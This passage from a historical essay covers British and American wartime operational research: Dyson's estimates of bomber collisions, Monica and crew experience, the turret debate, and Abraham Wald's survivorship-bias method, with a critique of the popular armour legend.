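or about half a per cent in two hours over Germany. If crews strayed so far that the stream was 30 miles wide, the risk would be a third of that. Dyson could not tell how far they strayed, and his estimate of the density was uncertain by a factor of ten. He used the formula only to set a limit. With the highest plausible value for every factor, collisions would destroy 1 per cent of the bombers on each raid, when total losses were about 5 per cent.

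He then looked for collisions that he could count. Crews often reported an explosion followed by two burning objects falling, but a single bomber breaking in half looked the same. Dyson trusted only the records of bombers that had collided over England and of bombers that had come home after colliding over Germany. He struck out one case in which two Mosquitos, fast two-seat bombers, had bumped into each other over Munich. One of the pilots admitted that they had been having a mock dogfight. That left seven non-lethal collisions between heavy bombers over Germany. Over England, as he remembered it, there were three lethal collisions for every non-lethal one. If the same was true over Germany,

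7 × 3 = 21 lethal collisions

21 × 2 = 42 aircraft destroyed

42 ÷ 60,000 sorties = 0.07 per cent

Dyson knew that the ratio might differ over Germany. A damaged bomber had farther to fly home, but its crew had more reason to try, and he assumed that the two effects cancelled out. The official history says that the section could learn nothing from collisions over Britain, because they were few and happened in totally different conditions.

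The section later found a better figure for survival, which was that 64 per cent of the aircraft that collided over enemy territory went missing. The 14 aircraft in Dyson's seven non-lethal collisions got home. If they were the other 36 per cent, about 39 aircraft had collided and 25 had gone missing, which is 0.04 per cent of the sorties. By this check, Dyson's estimate was within the factor of two he had claimed.

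| Estimate | Share of sorties destroyed by collisions |
|---|---|
| Dyson's formula, with every factor at its highest | 1 per cent |
| Dyson's count | 0.07 per cent |
| Dyson's count, with the section's later survival figure | 0.04 per cent |
| Section's reports before the Normandy landings | At most 0.2 per cent |
| Section's report for April 1944 to January 1945 | At most 0.25 per cent |

*Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45*, a tally on the squadron history site 429sqn.ca, gives a similar result. It attributes the loss of 112 of the 5,807 bombers that failed to return between July 1942 and May 1945 to causes other than enemy action, mainly collision. That is about 2 per cent of the losses, or 0.1 per cent of sorties at a loss rate of 5 per cent.

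Smeed was therefore right that fighters were much more dangerous than collisions, but this alone does not show that the stream should be denser. Doubling the density would roughly double each bomber's risk of collision. If that risk was initially 0.25 per cent, the denser stream was worthwhile only if it reduced other losses by more than 0.25 per cent of sorties, or about a twentieth of all losses. Evidence from the early raids suggested a much larger reduction, and Harris ordered the streams to close up.

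### Window and the winter of 1943

On the night of 24 July 1943, the day before Dyson started work, the bombers that attacked Hamburg dropped Window for the first time. These bundles of aluminium-coated paper strips filled German radar screens with false echoes. Twelve of the 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, failed to return. At the usual loss rate of 5 per cent, about 40 would have been lost.

The section now recommended short raids, with 30 aircraft bombing each minute, up from ten. Raids longer than 35 minutes had a higher loss rate, and aircraft at the back of the stream did worse than those at the front. But within a month losses were back at 5 per cent. The German controllers could no longer follow single bombers, so they sent their fighters into the stream to find targets for themselves.

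Many officers now doubted that concentration was still wise, since it seemed to give these free-lance fighters many targets in one place. The section replied that scattered bombers would be easy targets for fighters directed from the ground, as they had been before Window. It advised the Command to keep each stream compact but to send several small streams to different targets. On 18 November 1943, when one force went to Berlin and another to Mannheim, most of the German fighters went to Mannheim, and only nine of the 444 bombers sent to Berlin were lost.

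The section had also warned in a memorandum that the raids had become predictable. It wanted the Command to split the force or use two widely separated routes, and to stop dropping route markers, which probably helped the Germans more than the bombers. Headquarters saw the value but would not change until it was sure the old tactics no longer worked. Harris ordered the change early in 1944, after several bad nights.

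Two raids in March 1944 did not follow the new tactics. Bomber Command lost 72 of 791 bombers on the Berlin raid and 94 of 795 on the Nuremberg raid. At a loss rate of 5 per cent, it would have lost 79 aircraft instead of 166. The old tactics were probably not the only reason. On the Berlin raid, selected navigators measured the wind and radioed it back for the rest of the force to use. The section found that these navigators had not believed how strong the wind was. Apart from these two raids, the loss rate fell steadily after the tactics changed.

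The scientists had also been slow to see why losses were rising. They mapped every raid but left out the movements of the German fighters, which they had from intercepted radio messages. The official history says they would probably have found the reason sooner if the maps had shown these movements.

In summer, crews complained that the northern sky was too light. Planners had worked out the hours of darkness from the *Nautical Almanac*, with a correction for height, but the section found that this method was wrong. A bomber stood out sharply against the sky towards the sun, and fighters could attack from the side that gave them this view. In the spring of 1944 Dyson flew for several nights in an old Hudson, measuring the brightness of the sky through an open window. The official history's account of the problem fits his. The scientists advised bombers to fly low, keep south and spend less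 time over Germany. In June Harris approved their plan to send 300 bombers to the Ruhr in six waves by different routes.

### Flying straight through flak

Crews under anti-aircraft fire changed course and climbed or dived by up to 1,000 feet to spoil the gunners' aim. In October 1942 Army scientists tested this with members of the Bomber Command section watching, and found that an aircraft was about as likely to be hit whether it weaved or not.

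A shell took many seconds to reach a bomber's height, so the gunners had to aim at where they expected the bomber to be when it arrived. If their errors were larger than the distance a pilot moved by weaving, he was as likely to fly into a burst as away from one. Over a big target, the guns were also firing at many bombers flying close together.

Harris was unhappy with the standard of bomb aiming and asked the section for its opinion. On 5 May 1943, after reading its conclusions, he told all groups that evasive action over a heavily defended target was meaningless. He said it made collisions more likely and accurate bombing impossible, so the Command would have to attack the target again. A force of 500 bombers losing 5 per cent per raid would lose 25 aircraft if it hit the target the first time, and 50 if weaving made it miss and go back. A later memorandum to crews allowed one exception,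 for aircraft caught in searchlights. The order applied to target areas, and Dyson says crews went on weaving for the rest of the flight.

American bombers flew by day in formation, which left each pilot little room to weave. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, analysts at the US Eighth Air Force interviewed many crew members, including men who had been shot down and survived, and found that stragglers were in the most danger. When flak hit an engine, the bomber lost power and dropped out of formation, and half a dozen fighters attacked it almost at once. The analysts' remedy was armour around the engines. They also found that a group bombed much more accurately if every aircraft released its bombs when the leader did, rather than each bombardier choosing his own moment, which was standard procedure. This too depended on holding formation over the target.

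### The crews who switched off Monica

Monica was a small radar in the bomber's tail that made the intercom squeal when another aircraft came up behind, and squeal faster as it came closer. In a dense stream there was nearly always another bomber behind to set it off. *Monica* (1943), a typed page in the International Bomber Command Centre's Digital Archive, is a story about these false signals. Crews usually switched Monica off so they could talk to each other.

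Smeed asked Dyson whether Monica saved lives. Dyson compared aircraft only with others of the same type on the same raid, a method statisticians call stratification. Comparing all bombers that carried Monica with all that did not would have been misleading, because the Command had fitted it mainly to Halifaxes, which usually had higher losses than Lancasters, and sent the Lancasters on the more dangerous raids.

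Suppose N aircraft of one type fly on a raid, n of them carry Monica, and L of the N fail to return. If Monica makes no difference, the expected number of losses among those that carry it is

E = n × L / N

and the variance, which measures how far chance alone could move the result, is

V = n(N − n) × L(N − L) / (N²(N − 1))

Dyson worked out the expected losses and the variance for each raid and aircraft type, subtracted expected from observed losses, and added up the results. The example below uses invented figures to show the method.

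| | With Monica | Lost | Without Monica | Lost | Expected losses with Monica | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifaxes | 160 | 9 | 40 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Lancasters | 40 | 1 | 160 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 200 | 10 | 200 | 5 | 9 | 2.3 |

Bombers with Monica had a loss rate of 5 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for those without it, but most of the aircraft that carried it were Halifaxes, which had higher losses anyway. Compared with similar aircraft, one more Monica bomber was lost than expected. The standard deviation is 1.5, so chance could easily account for the difference.

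Dyson's real total was also slightly positive and smaller than its standard deviation. He concluded that Monica was "statistically worthless" and that the crews had been right. His figures show that fitting the radar saved no measurable number of bombers, but most crews had switched it off, so the figures cannot show what would have happened if they had listened to it.

According to the Bomber Command Museum Archives, the Germans quickly developed a receiver that let their fighters home in on Monica's signal. This was another reason to switch Monica off, but the crews did not know about it.

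### Did experience help?

At one point only about a quarter of crews survived a full tour of 30 operations, equivalent to a constant loss rate of 4.5 per cent per operation (0.955³⁰ ≈ 0.25). The Command told new crews that their chances would improve after the first few operations, and they believed it. Dyson divided the crews on each raid into experienced and inexperienced and applied the same method as for Monica. He found that experience did not reduce losses.

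The section's other work had found the opposite. After heavy Halifax losses in the autumn of 1942, it counted the trips each missing pilot had made as a second pilot, or on easier "fresher" raids, before flying as captain against main targets. Pilots with fewer than three such trips had survived about two main operations on average, and those with six had survived about eight. Later studies for two of the groups again found that inexperience was the main factor.

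The Halifax figures are weaker than they look, because they describe only the pilots who were lost. If all new pilots had averaged two operations, about half of them would have been lost on every raid. The average among the lost also depends on how many operations the pilots had had time to fly. If every pilot runs the same 5 per cent risk on each raid, then among pilots who have had time for only four operations, those lost will have lasted about two and a half on average. Among pilots who have had time for 30, the average will be about 12. If the pilots with the fewest practice trips were also the newest arrivals, the scientists could have found a large difference even if practice had no effect.

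Dyson's comparison avoids this problem because he compared losses with all the crews who flew. It should also have been biased towards finding that experience helped. If some crews were better than others, the worst would tend to be lost early, so the experienced crews would be safer on average even if nobody learned anything. But Dyson gives neither his figures nor his definition of an experienced crew, so readers can't tell how small an effect he could have detected.

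Each finding may be right for its own period. In 1942 a new captain could lose a Halifax through his own mistakes, and a few trips beside an experienced pilot may have prevented that. Dyson studied later raids, and he thought that by then fighters were attacking many crews without warning. The Command acted on the Halifax study by sending new pilots on cross-country flights, two or three sorties as second pilots and two minelaying flights before they captained a bomber against a main target. Dyson says the Command never accepted his result.

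### Two turrets and two gunners

Dyson's result on experience strengthened his and Smeed's belief that the bombers' guns were useless. They wanted to remove two gun turrets from every heavy bomber and reduce its crew from seven to five. A Lancaster had three turrets, with two machine guns in the nose, two on top of the fuselage and four in the tail, according to the IBCC Digital Archive's *A Year in the Life*. Dyson doesn't say which two turrets he meant, but they were presumably the ones on top and in the tail, because the bomb aimer usually manned the nose guns and removing them wouldn't have reduced the crew.

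Turrets were heavy and slowed the aircraft. Dyson wrote that a bomber would have flown 50 miles an hour faster without them. At a loss rate of 5 per cent, Bomber Command lost five bombers and 35 men in every 100 sorties. A bomber cruising at 250 miles an hour instead of 200 would have spent a fifth less time over Germany. If losses had fallen in proportion, 100 sorties would have lost four bombers and, with crews of five instead of seven, 20 men. Even if fighters had found unarmed bombers easier to shoot down and the loss rate had risen to 7 per cent, Bomber Command would have lost seven bombers in every 100 sorties but still 35 men.

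Other evidence counted against the guns. No. 5 Group had begun encouraging its gunners to open fire first, believing that fighters would shy away. The section compared No. 5 Group with No. 1 Group over the four months before the change and the four months after. It concluded that being too ready to fire had made attacks more likely, and that more bombers were being damaged by other bombers' guns.

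But Dyson cites no flight trial for the 50 miles an hour that a Lancaster would supposedly gain without turrets, and even with that gain it would have been slower than the fighters chasing it. The gunners were also lookouts, and a pilot warned in time could dive away. In the squadron site's tally, 1,728 bombers came home with damage from fighters, against 2,278 known to have been shot down by them. The tally doesn't show how many of the survivors were saved by a gunner, and the unknown losses probably include many more bombers shot down by unseen fighters. Bomber Command had no safe way to find out in advance how the Germans would attack bombers that could not shoot back, but it could have sent out a few squadrons without turrets and compared their losses with the rest, as Dyson had done for Monica.

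After the heavy losses of 1942, the Command removed the nose turret from many Halifaxes and removed the top turret from some of them as well. The Lancasters that attacked the Ruhr dams in 1943 also flew without a top turret, though still with seven men. All these aircraft kept their rear gunner, so they did not test the idea of removing both the rear and top gunners.

The section also did a narrower study of ammunition. A heavy bomber could carry 18,000 rounds, weighing more than 1,000 pounds. In combat, gunners in the top turret fired 235 rounds on average, or six to seven seconds of fire from its two guns. The rear turret needed no more than 2,000 rounds in 99 per cent of combats, and no more than 550 in 75 per cent. The scientists recommended loading the rear turret with 3,000 rounds instead of the 10,000 it had space for, which would have saved roughly 400 pounds. They wanted to keep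 the space in case conditions changed. Their figures came from combats that gunners had survived to report, but the extra 1,000 rounds above the 99 per cent level left some room for error.

According to Dyson, nobody seriously pressed the turret proposal on Harris because Basil Dickins, the head of the section, lacked the courage to challenge the image of gallant gunners defending their crewmates. The official history does not mention the proposal. But Harris accepted blunt criticism on other subjects. In *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, Wakelam (2011) cites a July 1942 report by the section, found in the Command's files, on the Command's failed attacks on Essen. The officer in charge of operations wrote that the report had proved "the inefficacy of our present methods", and Harris told the groups to brief their crews from it. Wakelam also quotes Dickins as saying that commanders welcomed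 frank advice, even when they had not asked for it. Gordon, reviewing Wakelam's book *The Science of Bombing*, objects that it leans too heavily on the section's own history of its work, which Dickins signed. That objection does not apply to the notes that Harris and his staff wrote on the Essen report. Those notes make it more plausible that Harris would have considered the turret proposal, as Dyson thought he might.

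### The guns that fired upwards

From 1943 many German night fighters carried guns that pointed steeply upwards, a system called *Schräge Musik*, or "crooked music". The pilot flew underneath a bomber, where he could see it against the sky but its gunners could not see him, and fired into it. Dyson says that the section's greatest failure was not discovering this system until it was too late to do anything, and that the system destroyed thousands of bombers. He gives no source for that number, which would have to include a large part of all the bombers that fighters shot down, even if losses of unknown cause are counted among them.

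He thought the section had missed two clues. One was that experienced crews died as often as new ones, which suggested attacks that no skill could avoid. The other came from evaders, men shot down over occupied countries who made their way back to England. They were only about 1 per cent of those shot down, and Smeed interviewed one or two a week. Most said they had never seen a fighter, and that the aircraft fell apart after a burst of cannon fire.

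Each clue had other explanations. A fighter attacking from behind on a dark night could also surprise a crew, and experience would not help much against a flak shell either. Holes in the underside of returning bombers would not have stood out, because flak fragments hit from below twice as often as from above. Upward-firing guns were not a new idea, though. S'land (2017), a contributor to a pilots' forum, writes in *Schräge Musik* that the RAF itself ordered designs for a fighter with such a gun in the late 1920s and tested two of the designs in 1931.

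The Command knew that fighters usually approached from below, where gunners could not look or fire because almost no British bomber had a turret underneath. Operators of H2S, a ground-scanning radar, had noticed fleeting echoes from other aircraft, and engineers developed a device called Fishpond to display them.

Gunners on top of the fuselage and in the tail would not have seen a fighter underneath, however good they were. This weakens Smeed and Dyson's case against the turrets, because they inferred that gunners were useless from how rarely they saw the fighters that killed them. The same evidence could have supported removing one turret and putting its gunner in the floor.

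## Abraham Wald's estimates from returning aircraft, and the legend about armour

Ground crews in England could count the holes in bombers that returned, but not in those that crashed in Germany, whose damage mattered most. An officer who judged from the returning aircraft alone risked survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. The same error is common in finance. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of an investor who averages the returns of today's mutual funds, which leaves out the funds that did badly and closed.

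Abraham Wald (1902–1950), a mathematician in New York, worked out how to estimate the damage on missing aircraft, and his calculations survive. There is much less evidence that he told anyone where to put armour, as he does in the best-known story about this bias. According to the story, American officers in 1943 wanted to add armour where their returning bombers had the most holes. Wald told them to protect the engines instead, which had few holes because aircraft hit there had not come back. The story says the officers took his advice and saved many crews.

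Wald came from Cluj, then in Austria-Hungary and now in Romania. He lost his academic post in Austria because he was Jewish, and moved to the United States. In 1942 he joined the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. W. Allen Wallis led the group, which worked on military problems for the US government. Its members included the economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler, who both later won Nobel Prizes. About 30 young women, mostly mathematics graduates, did the computing.

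### Dummy bullets

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) is a posthumous reprint of eight wartime memoranda in which Wald tried to estimate the chance that an aircraft would survive a hit. He started from figures that any air force had: how many aircraft had gone out, how many had come back, and how many hits each returning aircraft had taken.

Let q₁ be the chance that an aircraft survives its first hit, q₂ the chance that it survives a second hit after surviving the first, and so on. The chance of surviving two hits is then q₁ × q₂, and the chance of surviving three is q₁ × q₂ × q₃.

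Wald imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark an aircraft without harming it. Every aircraft would then come home, and the ground crews could count all the hits. With real bullets, only a share, q₁ × q₂, of the aircraft with exactly two marks would survive. So if 72 aircraft come home with two hits and q₁ × q₂ is 0.72, then 72 ÷ 0.72 = 100 aircraft would have come home with two marks from dummy bullets.

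The same division works for any number of hits. Let N be the number of aircraft sent out, A₀ the number that return unhit, A₁ the number that return with one hit, and so on up to n, the largest number of hits on any returning aircraft. Adding up the groups gives every aircraft that the enemy hit at all, which is also N − A₀:

A₁/q₁ + A₂/(q₁q₂) + … + Aₙ/(q₁q₂…qₙ) = N − A₀

This is Wald's basic equation. Everything in it except the q's comes from records of the aircraft that returned and the number sent out.

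In his first example, with invented figures, 400 aircraft go out and 20 are lost. Of the 380 that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. There are five unknown q's and only one equation, so Wald began by assuming that they are all equal. An aircraft that has already survived some hits is then as likely as a fresh one to survive the next, and

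32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The left side is about 72 when q is 0.9 and about 90 when q is 0.8. The two sides are equal when q is 0.851, so each hit has about a 15 per cent chance of bringing an aircraft down.

### Finding the missing hits

The same figures show how many hits the 20 missing aircraft had taken. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Casselman says he finds the dummy bullets a bit obscure and offers a derivation that starts from the most heavily damaged aircraft.

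Two aircraft came home with five hits. If 85.1 per cent of aircraft survive each hit, then 2 ÷ 0.851 = 2.35 aircraft must have been hit a fifth time. All of these had survived a fourth hit, and so had the two that came home with four. That makes 4.35 survivors of a fourth hit, so 4.35 ÷ 0.851 = 5.11 aircraft must have been hit a fourth time. Repeating the calculation back to the first hit gives the whole table.

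| Hit | Aircraft that received it | Aircraft it brought down | Aircraft that returned without another hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80.00 | 11.92 | 32 |
| Second | 36.08 | 5.38 | 20 |
| Third | 10.71 | 1.60 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5.11 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Fifth | 2.35 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Total | | 20.01 | 60 |

The losses add up to 20, apart from a rounding difference of a hundredth. About 12 of the 20 missing aircraft were shot down by their first hit. The second column adds up to 134 hits. The returning aircraft had taken 102 of these, so the missing ones had taken about 32. Dividing the 20 losses by the 134 hits again gives 15 per cent.

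This method separates how often the enemy hits an aircraft from how well the aircraft withstands hits. In Wald's second example, the enemy hits 70 per cent of the aircraft instead of 20 per cent, and shoots down 20 per cent instead of 5, but q is 0.87, nearly the same as before. An officer who saw only the loss rates might have thought the second force was flying much weaker aircraft.

Wald assumed that every missing aircraft fell to enemy hits. If two of the 20 had crashed from engine failure without being hit, the enemy would have hit 78 aircraft, and q would be 0.86. The error is small if accidents cause few of the losses.

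He also assumed at first that the raid was so large that chance had no effect. He dropped this assumption in the sixth memorandum. If 25 of 500 aircraft are lost, his best estimate of q is 0.85, but the 95 per cent confidence limits are 0.80 and 0.91. The chance that a hit brings an aircraft down could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 20 per cent. A commander would have needed the records of many raids to say whether a new type of aircraft was tougher than an old one.

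### When each hit weakens the aircraft

The assumption that a damaged aircraft is as tough as a new one is doubtful, since a bomber that has lost one engine is less likely to survive losing another. Wald therefore asked what he could conclude if he assumed only that an aircraft's chance of surviving another hit never improves as it takes more hits. The equation then has more than one possible solution, but it still rules some out.

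| Hits | Chance of surviving them all, if every hit is equally dangerous | Lowest possible chance, if later hits may be more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The last figure is the easiest to follow. Suppose that the first four hits do no serious harm and the fifth is usually fatal. All 20 missing aircraft could then have been lost to a fifth hit. Two others came home with five hits, so two of 22 aircraft would have survived a fifth hit, and 2 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.09. The records of returning aircraft are consistent with this possibility, even if an engineer might think it unlikely.

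The lowest possible chance of surviving one or two hits is almost the same as the estimate that assumes an aircraft is equally likely to survive each hit. For four or five hits it is far lower, so the simple estimate could be badly wrong for heavily damaged aircraft.

An engineer's judgement can narrow the range. In another invented raid, the enemy hits 22 per cent of the aircraft and shoots down 9 per cent of the whole force. Wald assumed that the chance of surviving each hit is between 10 and 20 per cent lower than for the hit before. The chance of surviving one hit is then between 0.84 and 0.97, and the chance of surviving five hits is between 0.09 and 0.15. Exact answers required solving many equations by hand, so he also worked out quicker approximations.

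### Engines, fuselage and fuel

Wald's fifth memorandum was the first to address where on an aircraft a hit does most harm, the question at the centre of the story. In his example, 41 of 400 aircraft are lost and the survivors return with 202 hits. The method above again gives a q of 0.85. He divided the aircraft into four parts and assumed that bullets land on each part in proportion to its exposed area.

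| Part | Share of exposed area | Hits expected from its area | Hits found on returning aircraft | Chance that one hit brings the aircraft down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27 per cent | 54 | 39 | 39 per cent |
| Fuselage | 35 per cent | 70 | 78 | 5 per cent |
| Fuel system | 15 per cent | 31 | 31 | 15 per cent |
| Everything else | 23 per cent | 47 | 54 | 2 per cent |

To get the last column for the engines, imagine 1,000 hits on the whole force. By area, 269 of them land on engines. The aircraft survive 850 of the 1,000, and the returning aircraft show that 19.3 per cent of survivable hits are on engines, which is 164. So aircraft survive 164 of 269 engine hits, or 61 per cent, and the other 39 per cent are fatal. As a formula,

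chance of surviving a hit on a part = q × (part's share of hits on returning aircraft) ÷ (part's share of all hits)

The fuselage has the most holes and is among the safest places to be hit, just as in the story. But the popular rule of putting armour where there are fewest holes would give the wrong answer here, because it ignores how many holes each part should have. Following it would mean armouring the fuel system, which has the fewest holes with 31, before the engines, which have 39. The engines are more vulnerable, since they are much larger and should have had 54.

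On these figures, about 105 of the 150 fatal hits in every 1,000 are on the engines and 17 on the fuselage. Armour that halved the danger of an engine hit would save roughly 14 of the 41 lost aircraft, while armour that did the same for the fuselage would save about two. These estimates ignore the weight of the armour, which would slow the aircraft or reduce its bomb load.

The weak point of Wald's estimates is that they depend on the share of all hits that land on each part of the aircraft, which nobody can learn from the returning aircraft. Wald gave the example of a force whose survivors have hits in only one area. The enemy might never hit the other area, or every hit there might be fatal, and the survivors would look the same in both cases. He suggested estimating the shares from how widely the enemy's guns scatter their fire, or by firing dummy bullets at an aircraft and recording where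 they land.

The result for the engines depends heavily on this figure. If they had received 19 per cent of all hits instead of 27 per cent, a hit on an engine would have been no more dangerous than an average one. Wald recognised that the exposed area changes with the direction of attack, which may vary during a fight. He also showed how to find a lower limit on the chance of surviving a hit on a given part when each part's share of the hits was unknown, by assuming that hits on that part caused all the losses.

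In the eighth memorandum Wald also separated hits by weapon. Of 634 aircraft that attack a target, 32 are lost, and the rest return with 399 hits. He assumed that flak bursts in front of and below an aircraft, and that fighters attack head-on. On those assumptions, a flak hit has a 4.5 per cent chance of bringing an aircraft down, a machine-gun bullet 9 per cent, and a 20-millimetre cannon shell 17.5 per cent. A cannon shell that hits an engine has a 53 per cent chance, the highest in the table. That figure is based on only seven cannon hits on the engines of returning aircraft, when about 12 would be expected for the engines' area. If engines were no more vulnerable than the rest of the aircraft, chance would produce seven or fewer hits about one time in twenty.

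### Did anyone move the armour?

The examples in Wald's memoranda use only invented figures. The aircraft in the fifth memorandum has two engines, whereas the American heavy bombers over Germany had four. Wald did not recommend armour for any actual aircraft. He came closest at the end of the eighth memorandum, where he wrote that conclusions drawn from his table could serve as "guides for locating protective armor" and help to predict losses on future missions. So he had armour in mind, although Casselman writes that Wald offered no advice on what the military should do.

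The best evidence for the rest of the story is a short note that Wallis published in 1980, which Conversable Economist quotes at length. Wallis wrote that the military was "inclined to provide protection for those parts" that showed the most hits on returning aircraft. Wald assumed, "on good evidence", that hits were spread evenly over the aircraft. He saw that surviving aircraft would therefore have fewer hits on their more vulnerable parts, and he based his methods on this.

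Wallis had directed the group, so he was well placed to know what the officers were thinking. But he wrote more than 35 years later, and he did not name the officers, the type of aircraft or the source of the good evidence. He also didn't say that Wald argued with anyone, or that anyone changed the armour as a result. Casselman calls most of the rest of the popular story "plausible reconstruction". He interprets Wallis's memoir to mean that the group normally answered the questions put to it and hardly ever advised on how to use the answers.

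Wallis wrote a wartime paper called *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*, which may have contained advice on armour. Casselman wonders whether it still exists in some archive. Around 1980 Wallis gave a box of the group's loose papers to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. DePoy read everything, decided most of it was not worth keeping, and saved only Wald's memoranda. The group's final report and some other documents are in the US National Archives. Because so much was thrown away, the lack of an armour order among the surviving papers is only weak evidence that none existed.

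Wald's other wartime work is much better documented. A naval officer told Wallis that an experienced man could often see early in a long ammunition test that finishing it was pointless, and asked for a rule that would let others stop early too. Wald at first doubted that such a rule could match the existing tests, but two days later he telephoned to say he had found one that beat them. Thousands of wartime factories used the resulting method, sequential analysis, to check the quality of their products.

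We Are The Mighty's *How the Allies saved bombers* says that the services quickly adopted Wald's proposal to armour the engines, that far more bombers returned, and that engine armour became standard on the B-29, the large American bomber used against Japan. Neither the memoranda nor Wallis's note supports these claims. Even if B-29s did carry engine armour, the idea need not have come from Wald. Analysts at the US Eighth Air Force recommended armour around the engines, and they had some direct evidence about the missing aircraft because they had interviewed men who had been shot down.

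Air forces also placed armour for reasons unrelated to counting holes. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) includes a 1943 German-language teaching poster that marks the armour on the B-24, an American heavy bomber. The armour was mostly around the cockpit and the gun turrets, where the crew sat.

### Korea and Vietnam

Some popular accounts also say that the American services were still following Wald's recommendations in Korea and Vietnam. The claim probably comes from the Center for Naval Analyses' summary of Wald's reprinted memoranda, which says that analysts had used his method on data from both wars. The summary does not name the analysts or mention armour or any change to an aircraft.

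The US services studied combat damage from Vietnam to design better aircraft. In 1977 Gabbert and Streets, of the US Air Force's Flight Dynamics Laboratory, compared three jets that had flown there, the F-4, F-105 and F-100. They examined whether aircraft with two engines were more likely to survive than those with one, and how well changes to the fuel systems had worked. Wald's method was meant to answer this kind of question, but an analyst could also have studied it by comparing loss rates, so the study is not evidence that designers used his equation.

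### Where the red dots came from

Most people now learn the story from a drawing of an aircraft seen from above, with red dots clustered on the wings, fuselage and tail and none on the engines. Liu traced it to Cameron Moll, a web designer. Liu quotes Moll as saying that he "hastily plotted fictitious red dots on a poorly-chosen commercial aircraft outline" around 2005. Liu thinks the outline was a Douglas C-47, a military transport. Moll showed the drawing at a conference in Dallas in September 2006 to make a point about good design.

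In November 2016 a Wikipedia editor added a new version of the picture to the article on survivorship bias, using the outline of a Lockheed Ventura, a twin-engined bomber. This version is the one usually shared. The credit line reproduced in War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald’s Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives* describes the damage as hypothetical and notes that Wald's report had no illustrations, but people often copy the picture without the credit line.

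The popular drawing also has dots in the wrong places. Liu found that the Luftwaffe, the German air force, taught its airmen that the most vulnerable part of a B-24 was the wing between the inner engines, where the fuel tanks were. The drawing shows many dots there, but by the logic it is supposed to illustrate, that part of the wing should be nearly clear.

The story spread before the drawing did. Casselman suggests that it may have started with a letter to *Nature* in May 1989 from the statistician Stephen Stigler, George Stigler's son, who used Wald's work to explain a problem with the fossil record of trilobites. Stephen Stigler recalled that his father and Wallis had both mentioned the work in conversation several times. Since two members of the group remembered Wald's work on the officers' mistake, the mistake is more likely to have been real, but their recollections do not show that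 anybody corrected it.

### The British version

In a British version of the story, Bomber Command surveys the damage on its returning aircraft and proposes armour for the parts with the most holes. Blackett's team objects that the survey leaves out the bombers that did not return, and recommends armour for the parts with no holes. Some versions add that the team wanted to take men out of each crew so that fewer would die when a bomber was lost, and that the RAF refused.

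The details fit badly with what is known about the people involved. Blackett worked for other commands and the Admiralty. The proposal for smaller crews came from Smeed and Dyson, and if Dyson's account is right, Harris never had to refuse it. Later writers could easily have credited both ideas to Blackett because he was the most famous man in British operational research.

Bomber Command's scientists did understand the principle, though. Their March 1943 estimate of losses to falling bombs allowed for hits that would strike something vital and leave no aircraft to inspect. Wald made the same correction for enemy fire.

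## Why some advice was taken and some refused

No surviving paper shows Abraham Wald recommending armour for a particular aircraft, so nobody can say whether his estimates changed an officer's mind. The British scientists did make definite recommendations, and we can compare those that were taken with those that were refused. The entries below on cost, time and who stood to lose are rough judgements.

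| Recommendation | Could an officer follow the argument? | What a trial cost | How soon results would show | Who stood to lose | Did the service act, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint patrol aircraft white | Yes | Paint for a few aircraft | Months | Nobody | Yes, by the end of 1941 |
| Explode depth charges at 25 feet | Yes | Little, once a new pistol existed | Months | Nobody | Partly in 1941 (50 feet), fully in July 1942 |
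| Fill depth charges with Torpex | Yes, but experts disputed the gain | Some scarce explosive | Months | Bomber Command, which wanted the RDX | Yes, from April 1942 |
| Pack the bomber stream more densely | Yes | One raid | A few raids | Crews who feared collisions | Yes, by May 1942 |
| Stop weaving over the target | Yes | One order | Weeks | Crews who trusted weaving | Yes, May 1943 |
| Sail larger convoys | Yes | More ships at risk together for a few crossings | Months | Nobody outside the Admiralty | Yes, spring 1943 |
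| Send bombers in several streams by separate routes | Yes | One night's raid | A few raids | Nobody | Yes, early 1944 |
| Move up to 190 more bombers to the Bay of Biscay | Yes, but it rested on forecasts | The aircraft, for 4 to 12 months | Months | Bomber Command | No, March 1943 |
| Bomb German cities to break morale | Yes, but no figures supported the last step | Most of a year's output of bombers | More than a year | The Admiralty, which wanted bombers for the Atlantic | Yes, and already policy in February 1942 |
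| Remove two turrets and two gunners | Yes | A few squadrons at extra risk | Months | Gunners, and officers who believed in them | No |
| Accept that experience did not protect crews | With some statistics | Nothing | At once, from past raids | Commanders who used the promise to keep up morale | No |
| Enlarge the bombers' escape hatches | Yes | Alterations to some aircraft | Months | Unclear | Not before the war ended |

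An officer could follow the argument in nearly every row, including those where the service did nothing, so a clear argument was not enough. The accepted and refused advice differed more in how hard it was to try. Most of the successful recommendations needed only an order from the commander who received them, and he could cancel it if the next few raids or convoys went badly. The aircraft for the Bay would have come from Bomber Command, whose leaders would have gone without them for months before anyone knew the result.

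Cost does not fully explain which advice was taken. The government went ahead with city bombing, which was the most expensive proposal and the slowest to test. A few squadrons could have tried flying without turrets or with larger hatches, but none did.

### Blackett and Dickins

Freeman Dyson blamed the failure over the turrets on the character and position of his chief, Basil Dickins. According to Dyson, Blackett could threaten to resign if the admirals ignored him, because he was a world-famous scientist with a university career to go back to. The admirals also respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins was a civil servant who depended on Harris's good opinion and, Dyson says, gave him information rather than advice.

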